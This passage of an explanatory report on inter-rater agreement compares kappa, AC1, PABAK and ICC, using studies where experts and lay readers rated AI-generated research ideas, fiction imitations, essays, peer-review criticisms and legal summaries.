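| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.35 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly further on all four criteria. A stricter second panel can't easily explain this, because the human ideas kept almost the same scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness. Poorer execution is also an unlikely explanation. Researchers spent somewhat less time on the AI ideas (an average of 94 hours, compared with 113 for the human ideas), but reviewers gave both groups almost identical scores for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

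The human ideas ended up with higher scores on every criterion, but the evidence that they were better is weak. Their lead in excitement, effectiveness and overall quality was significant when Si and colleagues counted each review separately, but no difference was significant when they counted each idea once. The second analysis is safer, so the study shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that they ended up worse than the human ideas.

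Some of the fall was probably regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to move back towards the average when measured again. By chance, the AI ideas in the follow-up had started with higher effectiveness scores than AI ideas in general (6.00 against about 5.5), and the human ideas had started with lower scores than human ideas in general (4.83 against 5.10). If both groups had returned to their averages, the AI lead would have shrunk from 1.17 points to about 0.4. Instead, the human ideas finished 0.66 points ahead. Both groups had started close to their averages for novelty, so regression explains very little of the fall in novelty scores.

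The scores given before execution also poorly predicted how individual ideas would score afterwards. Correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from −0.32 to 0.21, and most were close to zero. With only 19 human and 24 AI ideas, and noisy ratings at both stages, the study could easily have missed a modest real relationship. But it offers no evidence that picking the highest-rated ideas would have led to better projects.

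The reviewers' comments help explain the change. Before execution, many reviewers assumed that the proposed method would work. One said the merit of an AI idea was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". Their overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but almost not at all with those for feasibility (0.10). After execution, reviewers criticised weak results, missing comparisons with existing methods and high computing costs.

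The first reviewers were impressed by one AI idea's proposal to have native speakers and cultural experts judge a model's answers. The researcher who carried out the idea used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer complained about the lack of human evaluation. Six AI ideas lost their human evaluations in this way, but even when the team excluded those six, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. Another AI idea relied partly on test material that didn't exist.

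The fall in novelty is harder to explain, because an idea doesn't become less original when its experiment fails. Reviewers using the second form counted papers published up to December 2024 as existing work, rather than up to July, but this applied to the human ideas as well. Disappointing results may have lowered reviewers' opinion of everything else, since overall scores in the follow-up correlated highly with scores on every other criterion. Some methods may also have looked less original once reviewers could see the code and a full description. In that case, the first reviewers had shared a tendency to overrate the novelty of the AI ideas, and adding more reviewers would not have corrected the error.

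## Trained writers judging AI literary prose

Si and colleagues thought their reviewers disagreed partly because they were judging ideas without results. Readers of fiction judge a finished text, so this source of disagreement shouldn't arise. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and language models to imitate 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang and Margaret Atwood, and asked two groups of readers which imitations were better.

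Twenty-eight writers at leading US graduate programmes wrote the human imitations. Nearly all were studying for or held a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing. Each excerpt was up to 450 words long, and the writers worked from 20 sample passages by the author, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of the passage to recreate.

Three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote excerpts from the same instructions, making 150 pairs of one human and one AI excerpt. The team also fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, using the author's complete books except the passage it would have to imitate. Each fine-tuned model wrote one excerpt, which the team paired with each of the three human excerpts for that author, making another 90 pairs.

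Three of the 28 writers judged each pair, but never their own work. Nineteen general readers also judged each prompted pair, and 21 judged each fine-tuned pair. These readers came from a group of 516 people with college degrees whom the team recruited online. Neither group knew which excerpt was the AI's. For quality, they chose the better-written excerpt. For style, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the closer imitation. The writers made 1,440 of the 10,920 judgements.

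The table shows how often each group of readers chose the AI excerpt, and the Fleiss' κ for each group. The third column of figures is an estimate, calculated from κ, of how often two readers of the same pair agreed.

| AI text and question | Readers | Chose AI | κ | Two readers agree (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, style | Trained | 29% | 0.58 | 83% |
| | General | 51% | 0.10 | 55% |
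| Prompted, quality | Trained | 27% | 0.41 | 77% |
| | General | 57% | 0.08 | 55% |
| Fine-tuned, style | Trained | 74% | 0.54 | 82% |
| | General | 80% | 0.26 | 77% |
| Fine-tuned, quality | Trained | 58% | 0.67 | 84% |
| | General | 70% | 0.12 | 63% |

Trained readers clearly preferred human writing to text from prompted AI models, but preferred text from fine-tuned models to human writing. General readers leaned towards the prompted AI text on quality, and fine-tuning strengthened their preference for AI text.

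The paper reports these preferences as odds ratios, which make them look larger. It gives an odds ratio of 8.16 for trained readers on fine-tuned style and calls this an eight-fold preference, but those readers chose the AI excerpt less than three times as often as the human one (74% against 26%). The statistical model divides the odds of choosing an AI excerpt by the odds of choosing a human one. In a choice between two texts, the second odds are the inverse of the first, so the odds ratio is the square of the ordinary odds.

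The team evidently recorded readers' choices as "AI" or "human", not as "first excerpt" or "second excerpt". With the excerpt categories, general readers' 80% preference for fine-tuned style would by itself have produced a κ of about 0.33 or more, but the reported value is 0.26. With "AI" and "human" as the categories, a preference that applies equally to every pair adds nothing to κ, because it raises observed and chance agreement alike. Trained readers therefore could not have reached 0.58 through a general dislike of AI text alone, and must have agreed about which pairs were exceptions.

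This also explains why general readers judging fine-tuned style have a lower kappa in the table (0.26) than trained readers judging prompted quality (0.41), even though both groups agreed about 77% of the time.

### Why agreement depends on the gap between the texts

Choosing between two texts is easy when one is much better and close to a coin toss when they are equally good. Suppose all readers apply the same standard, but each reader's impression of each text includes a random error with a standard deviation of one point. If the AI text is better in half of the pairs, agreement depends on the gap like this:

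| True gap between the texts | A reader picks the better text | Two readers agree | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 57% | 51% | 0.02 |
| 1 point | 76% | 64% | 0.27 |
| 2 points | 92% | 86% | 0.71 |
| 3 points | 98% | 97% | 0.93 |

The readers are equally careful in every row, so a high κ on pairs may mean that they share a precise standard, or only that the researchers chose pairs with obvious winners.

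### A shared standard or obvious winners

The trained readers may have agreed because their training taught them to value the same things, or because one excerpt in each pair was much better.

Fine-tuning brought the AI excerpts closer to the human ones in quality, which allows a partial test of whether trained readers agreed because the AI text was obviously worse. Readers went from choosing the human excerpt 73% of the time to choosing the AI excerpt 58% of the time. Their agreement should have fallen if it had depended on an obvious gap, but κ for quality rose from 0.41 to 0.67. Part of the increase comes from lower chance agreement, because choices were more evenly divided. If raw agreement had stayed at 77%, κ would still have risen to about 0.52. The rest of the increase reflects more actual agreement.

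For style, κ fell only from 0.58 to 0.54, and sampling error could easily explain the difference. The standard error is roughly 0.05 for 150 pairs and 0.06 for 90. The 0.06 is probably too low, because each fine-tuned excerpt appeared in three pairs, so one unusually good or bad excerpt affected all three.

The test is only partial because the overall result could be even while the AI excerpt was far better in some pairs and far worse in others. That seems to have happened here, because two trained readers could agree on quality 84% of the time only if about nine in ten of them preferred the same excerpt in a typical pair.

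However, general readers judged the same pairs and agreed much less. The corresponding estimate for them is about three in four for fine-tuned quality and two in three for prompted quality. The trained readers saw a wider gap between the texts than the general readers did, so the gap can't be a property of the texts alone. This favours the explanation that the trained readers shared a standard, which also made the winners obvious to them.

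Recognizing AI text may have helped trained readers agree about the prompted excerpts. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of these excerpts, and trained readers were less likely to choose excerpts with high detection scores. Their style and quality choices also correlated at 0.64, which suggests that the same clichés and overwrought metaphors counted against a text on both questions. With fine-tuned models, Pangram flagged only 3% of the AI excerpts and the correlation fell to 0.39, but trained readers still agreed. Recognizing AI text therefore can't explain much of their agreement about the fine-tuned models' excerpts.

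### Where the standard may come from

The question about quality mentioned only coherence, fluency and effectiveness, so readers had to decide most of what counted as good writing for themselves. In their written reasons, trained readers often objected to the same phrases. Three of them rejected a GPT-4o imitation of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte, and two of the three objected specifically to its comparison of passing weeks to overcooked spaghetti. The paper's printed examples were chosen from unanimous cases, however, so they illustrate the agreement but are weaker evidence of its cause.

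*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compares the reasons given by the same 28 writers with those given by 131 lay judges. The writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives and imagery, while the lay judges mostly wanted text that flowed and was easy to follow. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) similarly identifies a group of mostly lay readers who value readability and varied vocabulary. So general readers may have applied different criteria, rather than the same criteria less carefully.

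The trained readers may have learned their criteria in creative-writing programmes. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, who traced how these programmes spread maxims such as "show, don't tell" through American fiction. One trained reader used almost those words, complaining that a Gemini imitation of Junot Díaz "tells" where the original and the human imitation "show". The readers all lived in the United States and were between 25 and 35, and many came from the same few programmes. Trained readers from another country or generation might agree with one another just as well but prefer different texts.

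A shared standard may also be hard to write down. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, 2026) studied concepts that one language model could not convey to another in words, such as a comedian's "comic voice". People still showed moderate to high agreement on 76% of these concepts. So even a detailed scoring guide might not give untrained readers the standard that MFA graduates share.

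The study can't show that training caused the agreement, because people with similar tastes may choose the same programmes. The trained readers had also practised the task by writing imitations, and they earned $75 to $100 for every ten comparisons, while general readers earned about $15 an hour. Some general readers may have read carelessly. The team excluded people who spent under 30 seconds on a comparison, but most people would need several minutes to read two full-length excerpts, which total about 900 words. Requiring everyone to explain each choice in writing was a stronger safeguard.

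The general readers' choices had a consistent pattern when pooled, so inattention can't fully explain their disagreement. A κ of 0.08 for one reader implies a reliability of about 0.62 for a panel of 19. A second group of 19 general readers would therefore probably favour many of the same excerpts, even though any two individuals would often disagree. The three trained readers had a κ of 0.41 on the same question, which implies a reliability of about 0.68 for their panel.

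### Two earlier studies with wide gaps

Two studies from 2023 reported moderate agreement about AI fiction, and both compared texts of very different quality.

In *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues recruited ten experts (creative-writing teachers, literary agents and MFA-trained writers) to assess 48 stories. Twelve came from the *New Yorker*, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote another twelve with the same plots and similar lengths. Three experts judged each story on 14 pass-or-fail tests, such as whether the writer made the fictional world "believable at the sensory level".

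Fleiss' κ ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 and averaged 0.41. The last column below shows the estimated κ if the experts had passed stories from each source at that source's average rate and otherwise decided at random.

| Test | *New Yorker* stories that passed | AI stories that passed, by model | Reported κ | κ from source alone (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhetorical complexity | 89% | 3–11% | 0.66 | 0.65 |
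| Originality in theme and content | 75% | 0–19% | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Originality in form | 64% | 0–8% | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Originality in thought | 92% | 3–44% | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Understandability and coherence | 92% | 22–56% | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Average of all 14 tests | 85% | 9–30% | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The two averages are almost identical, so nearly all the agreement came from differences between the four sources, above all between the magazine's stories and the models'. The experts showed little sign of agreeing about which of two GPT-4 stories was better. The main exception is originality in theme and content, although with 48 stories and 14 tests, one result this far from the estimate could be partly luck.

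Experts agreed more on the number of tests each story passed, with a correlation of 0.69. Adding up 14 answers cancels some of the errors in each one. But the gap between sources matters here too, since *New Yorker* stories passed 11.9 tests on average and the models' stories passed between 1.2 and 4.2.

*A Confederacy of Models* (Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams, 2023) compared stories by five students and 12 language models about a fight between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, the hero of the comic novel *A Confederacy of Dunces*. Each student wrote one story and each model wrote five, for a total of 65. Ten creative-writing students scored the stories from 1 to 10 on ten criteria, with two raters per story.

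The raters' linearly weighted κ was 0.48, with a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.54, and their total scores correlated at 0.58. The range of quality was again very wide, from an average of 32 out of 100 for the weakest model, Alpaca, to 80 for GPT-4. The κ also combines all ten criteria, so it was raised by agreement that the stories were usually better structured (7.3 on average) than funny (3.4). The narrow interval probably treats the 650 pairs of scores as independent, although each of the 65 stories supplied ten of them. It would be considerably wider if only the stories were treated as independent.

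The two studies reached opposite conclusions about AI writing, with similar levels of agreement between raters. *New Yorker* authors easily beat the models, while GPT-4 outscored the students 80 to 70. Much of that difference probably comes from the choice of human writers, which an agreement coefficient doesn't measure.

### Korean essays: reliable totals, unreliable creativity scores

High agreement on a total score can also hide weak agreement on creativity. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature scored 30 argumentative essays, six by school students and 24 by four language models. They used 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The table gives intraclass correlations for absolute agreement.

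| Score | One reader | Mean of three readers | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.67 to 0.91 |
| Creative content | 0.19 | 0.41 | −0.07 to 0.69 |
| Creative expression | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.16 to 0.67 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 0.09 | 0.23 | −0.19 to 0.56 |

The AI essays averaged 71.8 points and the student essays 53.4. Spelling and suitably formal language accounted for 45% of that gap. An explicit rule gave full marks for spelling to essays with errors in under 1% of words, and every reader gave every AI essay full marks for it. Such differences between the AI and student essays help make the total score reliable, as does adding up 16 criteria.

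The readers' preparation may also have raised agreement. They had helped design the scoring guide after learning the sources of an earlier set of essays, and they guessed the source of each new essay while scoring it. They did not see the correct answers, but a shared idea of what AI writing looks like could still have influenced their scores.

The readers still did not clearly agree about creativity. The guide allowed only 0 or 10 points for creative content, so readers who disagreed about an essay scored it ten points apart. One reader gave a 10 to one of the six student essays, another to three and the third to four. The first reader gave more 10s to essays by Qwen2, one of the models, than to the students' essays, while the other two did the opposite. Students averaged 4.4 points for creative content and the models 1.4, but the gap could have been much smaller with a different panel of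 three.

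## Scientists judging criticisms written by AI reviewers

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists agreed almost perfectly about whether the criticisms were correct by one coefficient, but barely at all by another. Experts should find it easier to agree about this than about whether an essay is creative, because correctness seems a more factual question.

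The journals had published the original human reviews, and the researchers split up to three reviews per paper into separate points. Three AI models from late 2025 (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro) then reviewed the same manuscripts. The models could open the supplementary files, run the authors' code and search the web, but were limited to five points per paper. Each scientist worked on papers from their own subfield and rated every criticism on up to three criteria.

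| Criterion | Possible ratings | When scientists rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Correct; not correct | Always |
| Significance | Significant; marginally significant; not significant | Only if the criticism was correct |
| Evidence | Sufficient; requires more | Only if it was correct and at least marginally significant |

The later ratings would mean little for criticisms that failed the earlier ones, because a point that rests on a misreading can't be important, and how well a reviewer supported a trivial point hardly matters. Rating the criteria separately also revealed a trade-off that a single overall score would have hidden. The AI models were correct less often than the human reviewer whom the scientists considered best on each paper (82–86% against 92%), but their correct criticisms were more significant on average. GPT-5.2 did best overall, with 60.0% of its criticisms getting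 top ratings on all three criteria, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer.

For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently rated the same 908 criticisms. None of the scientists had a training or practice session beforehand. The table shows how closely the pairs agreed. AC1 is an alternative to κ that usually stays high when nearly all ratings are the same.

| Criterion | Written by | Criticisms | Same rating | κ | AC1 |
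|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Humans | 568 | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| | AI | 340 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Significance | Humans | 470 | 60.2% | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| | AI | 273 | 59.3% | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Evidence | Humans | 353 | 83.9% | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| | AI | 230 | 94.3% | 0.29 | 0.94 |

The number of criticisms falls from row to row because agreement on each criterion is measured only for criticisms that both scientists passed on the earlier ones. The later rows therefore leave out criticisms the scientists had already disagreed about. Across correctness and significance together, the two scientists gave the same answers for only about 53% of the 908 criticisms.

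The strangest result is for the correctness of human criticisms, where the scientists gave the same rating 84.7% of the time but κ was only 0.12 ("slight" on Landis and Koch's scale). AC1 was 0.81 ("almost perfect"). For the correctness of AI criticisms, raw agreement was only three percentage points higher, but κ was 0.47. The scientists agreed much less often on the significance of human criticisms than on their correctness, yet κ was nearly three times as high for significance.

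### Why kappa is low when most criticisms are correct

An invented set of 100 criticisms gives almost the same figures.

| | Second scientist: correct | Second scientist: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First scientist: correct** | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| **First scientist: incorrect** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| **Total** | 91 | 9 | 100 |

Observed agreement is 0.83 + 0.02 = 0.85. Agreement expected by chance is 0.90 × 0.91 + 0.10 × 0.09, or about 0.83, so

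κ = (0.85 − 0.828) / (1 − 0.828) ≈ 0.13

The two scientists agreed on 85 of the 100 criticisms, but two people assigning these labels at random, at the same rates, would agree on about 83. κ falls in this way when one label dominates. This is the prevalence effect, often called the kappa paradox.

The scientists agreed much less on the label "incorrect" than on "correct". Between them, they used "incorrect" 19 times, and in 4 of those cases the other scientist also called the criticism incorrect, so agreement on "incorrect" is 4/19, or 0.21. Agreement on "correct" is 166/181, or 0.92. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ*, an article for doctors, recommends this pair of figures, known as specific agreement, as the most informative summary of a two-by-two table.

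κ can also be read as a difference between two rates. When the first scientist calls a criticism incorrect, the second does too in 2 cases out of 10, or 20%. When the first calls it correct, the second calls it incorrect in 7 cases out of 90, or 8%. The gap is 12 percentage points, close to the κ of 0.13, and the two would match exactly if both scientists used the labels equally often.

In the study itself, both scientists must have called 470 of the 568 criticisms by human reviewers correct, because both went on to rate that many for significance. They agreed on whether 481 were correct, so they both called only 11 incorrect.

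| Correctness ratings | Human criticisms | AI criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Both scientists said correct | 470 | 273 |
| They disagreed | 87 | 42 |
| Both said incorrect | 11 | 25 |
| Both incorrect, expected by chance | about 5 | about 6 |
| Agreement on "correct" | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Agreement on "incorrect" | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The scientists agreed much better on which criticisms were faulty when an AI had written them, so the difference between the two kappas is not just a result of how kappa is calculated.

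The form of the criticisms may explain this. Every AI criticism stated a claim and quoted passages to support it, so the scientists had something definite to check. Human reviewers often wrote looser remarks. One example in the paper begins "Would the author advise using CASSCF" (a quantum chemistry method), and it isn't obvious what would make such a question incorrect. The scientists also had to choose "not correct" if any part of the main point was wrong or unclear, so the rating covered two different faults.

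The scientists could usually recognize the AI criticisms by their format, but a general suspicion of AI can't explain the higher κ, because it would have led both scientists to reject more AI criticisms without making them agree on which ones to reject.

Sampling error is a more serious concern. By McHugh's approximation, the 95% interval for κ is about −0.05 to 0.29 for human criticisms and 0.32 to 0.62 for AI criticisms. The true intervals are probably wider, because the criticisms came from only 27 papers and one unusually like-minded pair of scientists could have affected dozens of ratings.

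The ratings for evidence were even more lopsided. The reported figures imply that both scientists found the evidence insufficient for only about 8 of 583 criticisms and disagreed on about 70. For significance, scientists used all three ratings fairly often, so chance agreement was much lower and κ and AC1 were closer together.

### Two coefficients that stay high

**Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa** (PABAK) recalculates κ as if both raters had used every label equally often. With two labels, chance agreement is then always 0.5, and the formula becomes 2pₒ − 1. For the hundred criticisms, PABAK is 0.70. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026), which compares a model's and a person's decisions about which studies to include in a review, reports PABAK beside κ and notes that it depends only on observed agreement. PABAK is therefore stable, but it is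 just the percentage agreement on another scale, so it can't show whether the raters agreed about the rare label.

**AC1** comes from the statistician Kilem Gwet. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, derives it from a different idea of chance:

1. A rater either knows the right label or guesses. Two raters can match by luck only if at least one of them guesses.
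2. A guess is like a coin toss, so when at least one rater guesses, the two match half the time.
3. Nobody can see which ratings were guesses. But coin tosses push the labels towards an even split, so a very uneven split suggests that there were few guesses. If p is the average share of items that receive one of the labels, Gwet estimates the share of items with a guess as 4p(1 − p).
4. Half of those guesses produce a match, so chance agreement is 2p(1 − p).

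In the invented table, p is 0.905. The estimated share of items on which a rater guessed is 0.34, chance agreement is 0.17, and AC1 is (0.85 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17), or about 0.82.

In the next table, the two scientists always agree on 85% of the criticisms. Both call the same share of criticisms correct, and only that share changes.

| Rated correct | κ | PABAK | AC1 | Agreement on "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
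| 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 70% | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 90% | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 92.5% | −0.08 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0 |

All three coefficients are the same when the labels are evenly split. As "incorrect" becomes rarer, κ falls along with agreement on that label, while AC1 rises. In the last row the scientists never call the same criticism incorrect, and AC1 is at its highest.

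The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the significance ratings. Raw agreement was nearly equal for human and AI criticisms, but κ was higher for the human ones and AC1 was slightly higher for the AI ones. Scientists rated about two-thirds of the AI models' correct criticisms as "significant", compared with under half of the human reviewers', so ratings of the AI criticisms were more lopsided.

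### Whether kappa misleads

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti drew attention to the problem in their 1990 article *High agreement but low kappa*. Gwet illustrates it with two raters who judge whether each of 125 people has a trait. Both say yes for 118 people, they disagree about 7, and they never both say no. They agree 94% of the time, but Scott's π, a statistic closely related to κ, is −0.03, and κ is also slightly negative. AC1 is 0.94. Gwet considers it obvious that these raters are reliable and that the negative figure is wrong.

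Gwet's better argument is that κ can change a lot even when the raters' skill doesn't. Suppose two scientists each judge 92% of good criticisms and 92% of bad ones correctly, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree about 85% of the time whatever the proportion of bad criticisms, but κ will be 0.71 if half are bad and only 0.16 if 2% are. A low κ therefore doesn't prove that the scientists are careless or incompetent.

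Another objection to κ is that it calculates chance agreement as if every rating were random. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) explains that Gwet finds this unacceptable, because most raters are plainly not guessing. It also gives the reply of Kraemer and colleagues (2002) that high reliability is hard to achieve with any measure when the items are very alike. On this view, κ is low because the raters have shown little ability to tell the items apart, which is what reliability means. Gwet's 125 people can also be described this way, since in seven cases one rater said that the person lacked the trait, and the other rater disagreed every time.

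Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, add a mathematical objection. Gwet uses 2p(1 − p) for chance agreement, but this is also the rate at which two independent raters would disagree if both used the labels at the same rates. It shrinks as the labels become more lopsided, even though accidental agreement becomes more common. AC1 can therefore be high even if the two sets of ratings are unrelated. In one of their examples, two raters each say yes to 90% of items and disagree as often as those rates allow. They still agree on 80% of items, which gives an AC1 of 0.76 and a κ of −0.11.

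This objection applies to the peer-review study. If the two scientists had labelled each set of criticisms at random, at the rates they actually used, AC1 would have been about 0.79 for human criticisms and about 0.70 for AI criticisms. The reported values were 0.81 and 0.84, so only the AI figure is well above what random labelling would have given.

"Almost perfect" is therefore the wrong description of the scientists' agreement about human criticisms. Kim and colleagues took the phrase from a scale that Landis and Koch designed for κ. Vach and Gerke argue that nobody should apply this scale to AC1, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same advice. Vach and Gerke trace the practice to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* by Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), an influential study of personality-disorder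 diagnoses in 67 patients that Gwet co-wrote.

*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than several versions of κ when raters chose between two labels. This is a practical advantage, but the paper also repeats Vach and Gerke's point that switching from κ to AC1 changes what the researcher is measuring.

The dispute is easier to settle once each coefficient is matched to a question. These are the answers for the hundred invented criticisms.

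| Question | Measure | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How often did the scientists give the same rating? | Percentage agreement, or PABAK on another scale | 85%, or 0.70 |
| How often did they agree, leaving out lucky matches between coin-toss guesses? | AC1 | 0.82 |
| How far does one scientist's rating help to predict the other's? | κ | 0.13 |
| When one scientist says "incorrect", how often does the other? | Agreement on "incorrect" | 0.21 |

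Both sides can be right about the same data, because scientists can be accurate overall even when most of their "incorrect" labels are mistakes. If Gwet's assumptions about skill hold for the human criticisms in the peer-review study, the agreement rate implies that each scientist was right about 92% of the time and that only about 1.5% of the criticisms were truly incorrect. Each scientist called nearly 10% of them incorrect, so about six out of seven of those labels would be mistakes. For AI criticisms, the same calculation gives about 8% truly incorrect, and slightly more than half of the "incorrect" labels would be justified.

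These estimates assume that scientists are equally accurate about good and bad criticisms, which may well be false. Still, they show that competent raters can produce a label that is nearly useless for picking out individual items. AC1 is suitable for supporting the claim that the scientists usually gave the same rating. Anyone who wants to remove incorrect criticisms from a review before the paper's authors see it needs κ or, better, the agreement on the rating "incorrect".

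κ has a blind spot of its own. It is exactly zero whenever one rater uses a single label throughout and the other does not, because observed and chance agreement are then equal. A scientist who checked every criticism carefully and found nothing wrong would produce the same zero as one who never read them.

### Legal summaries that nearly all scored five

The prevalence effect also occurs on longer rating scales. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used the language model DeepSeek V3 to divide Italian tax-court judgments into separate legal issues and summarize each one. Two experts with doctorates in tax law independently scored the results for 28 issues on nine qualities, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Unlike the scientists in the peer-review study, these experts had written the scoring guidelines together and practised on other judgments first.

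The experts gave identical scores for form (coherence, readability and legal terminology) to 22 of the 28 summaries (78.6%) and were never more than one point apart, but κ was −0.11. Their averages, 4.86 and 4.93, fit only one pattern of scores, in which one expert gave a 4 to four summaries, the other gave a 4 to two different summaries, and every other score was a 5. With these scores, the agreement expected by chance was 80.6%, higher than the observed agreement, so κ was negative.

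The paper's preferred coefficient, AC2, was 0.98. AC2 extends AC1 to ordered scales by giving partial credit when ratings are close but not identical. With quadratic weights on a five-point scale, a one-point gap counts as only a sixteenth of the largest possible disagreement, so six such gaps among 28 summaries barely lower AC2.

The experts' scores for how general or specific each issue was show the opposite pattern. Exact agreement was 64.3%, the lowest of all nine qualities, but the quadratically weighted κ was 0.48 because the scores varied enough for the experts to show some agreement about which issues were better. Both experts gave every issue a 5 for its outcome, so AC2 was 1.00 and κ could not be calculated, since its formula then divides zero by zero.

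Piccioli and colleagues regard κ as uninformative on its own when nearly all scores are the same. That is reasonable for their purpose of showing that experts found the summaries good, which the averages near 5 support. The AC2 of 0.98 adds no evidence that the experts could tell a better-written summary from a worse one, but this matters little because the choice was between a 4 and a 5. It matters more in the peer-review study, where the rare label marked the criticisms that might mislead a paper's authors.

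## Six experts rating AI ideas about differential equations

An agreement figure can describe the reliability of one rater or of a panel's average, and the two can differ widely. In *Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2024) had six specialists rate 22 AI-generated research ideas. They reported good agreement about originality and poor agreement about feasibility. Both findings are for the average of the six scores, and a single specialist's ratings were much less reliable on both criteria.

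The ratings were a check on LiveIdeaBench, a benchmark that gives a language model one scientific keyword and asks for an idea of up to 100 words. It covers 41 models and 1,180 keywords, which produce too many ideas for people to score, so language models (LLM judges) score them instead. Three judges, drawn at random from a panel of ten, rate each idea from 1 to 10 for originality, feasibility and clarity.

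The team tested whether specialists would give similar scores, using the ideas for one keyword, "partial differential equations". Scientists use these equations to model things like air flow and the spread of heat. Eleven of the models generated two ideas each, and six unpaid experts scored them on the same three scales without knowing which model had written each one.

| Criterion | ICC, mean of six experts | Reliability of one expert | Correlation between experts' and LLM judges' averages |
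|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.823 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Feasibility | 0.453 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Clarity | 0.782 | 0.37 | 0.42 |

The paper labels its ICCs as absolute agreement, but recalculating them from its individual scores gives the same values only with the consistency form, which ignores differences in how strictly the experts rate. The absolute-agreement ICCs are about 0.77, 0.40 and 0.64. The ICC for clarity drops the most because the strictest expert gave clarity an average of 3.4 and the most lenient gave it 6.9.

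### How averaging raises reliability

The column for one expert comes from the Spearman–Brown formula, which assumes a simple model of a score. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard version, X = T + E, where X is the score, T is the true score and E is error. Here, T is the average score that infinitely many similar experts would give an idea. E is everything else that affects the score, such as a lapse of attention or one expert's preference for wavelets.

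1. Let V be the variance of the true scores across ideas and S the variance of one expert's errors. The reliability of one expert is r = V / (V + S). It is also the expected correlation between two experts, because T is all that their scores have in common.
2. Now average the scores of k experts. T is the same for all of them, so V stays as it was. Independent errors partly cancel, and the variance of their average is S/k.
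3. The reliability of the average is therefore R_k = V / (V + S/k), or kV / (kV + S).
4. Dividing the top and bottom by V + S gives

R_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

For originality, the printed scores give V = 1.39 and S = 1.79, so r is 1.39/3.18, or 0.44. Averaging the scores of six experts reduces the error variance to 0.30 and raises reliability to 1.39/1.69, or 0.82.

The formula also works backwards. Solving for r gives r = R_k / (k − (k − 1)·R_k), which turns a panel's 0.453 for feasibility into 0.453/3.735, or 0.12, for one expert. Solving for k gives the panel needed for a target reliability R:

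k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

For a target of 0.80 this is 4(1 − r)/r. Originality needs 5.2 experts, so six in practice, and feasibility needs 29.

| Experts on the panel | Originality | Feasibility | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 29 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

These panels are large enough to compare the ideas with one another, but absolute agreement would require about 8 experts for originality and 37 for feasibility.

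*PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawings by language models, uses the same calculation to plan its ratings, with a target of 0.75. It reports a reliability of 0.39 for a single creativity rating in an earlier collection of 11,075 drawings by people, close to the experts' 0.44 for originality. The formula shows what extra raters would add, but a study with a fixed budget has to weigh them against extra items.

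The panel sizes are rough estimates because the experts rated only 22 ideas. The 95% interval for the six experts' reliability runs from about 0.68 to 0.92 for originality, so reaching a reliability of 0.80 might take anywhere from 3 to 12 experts. For feasibility, the interval runs from about 0 to 0.74, so nine experts might be enough, or it might be impossible to reach 0.80 with a panel of any size.

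### Why feasibility scored so low

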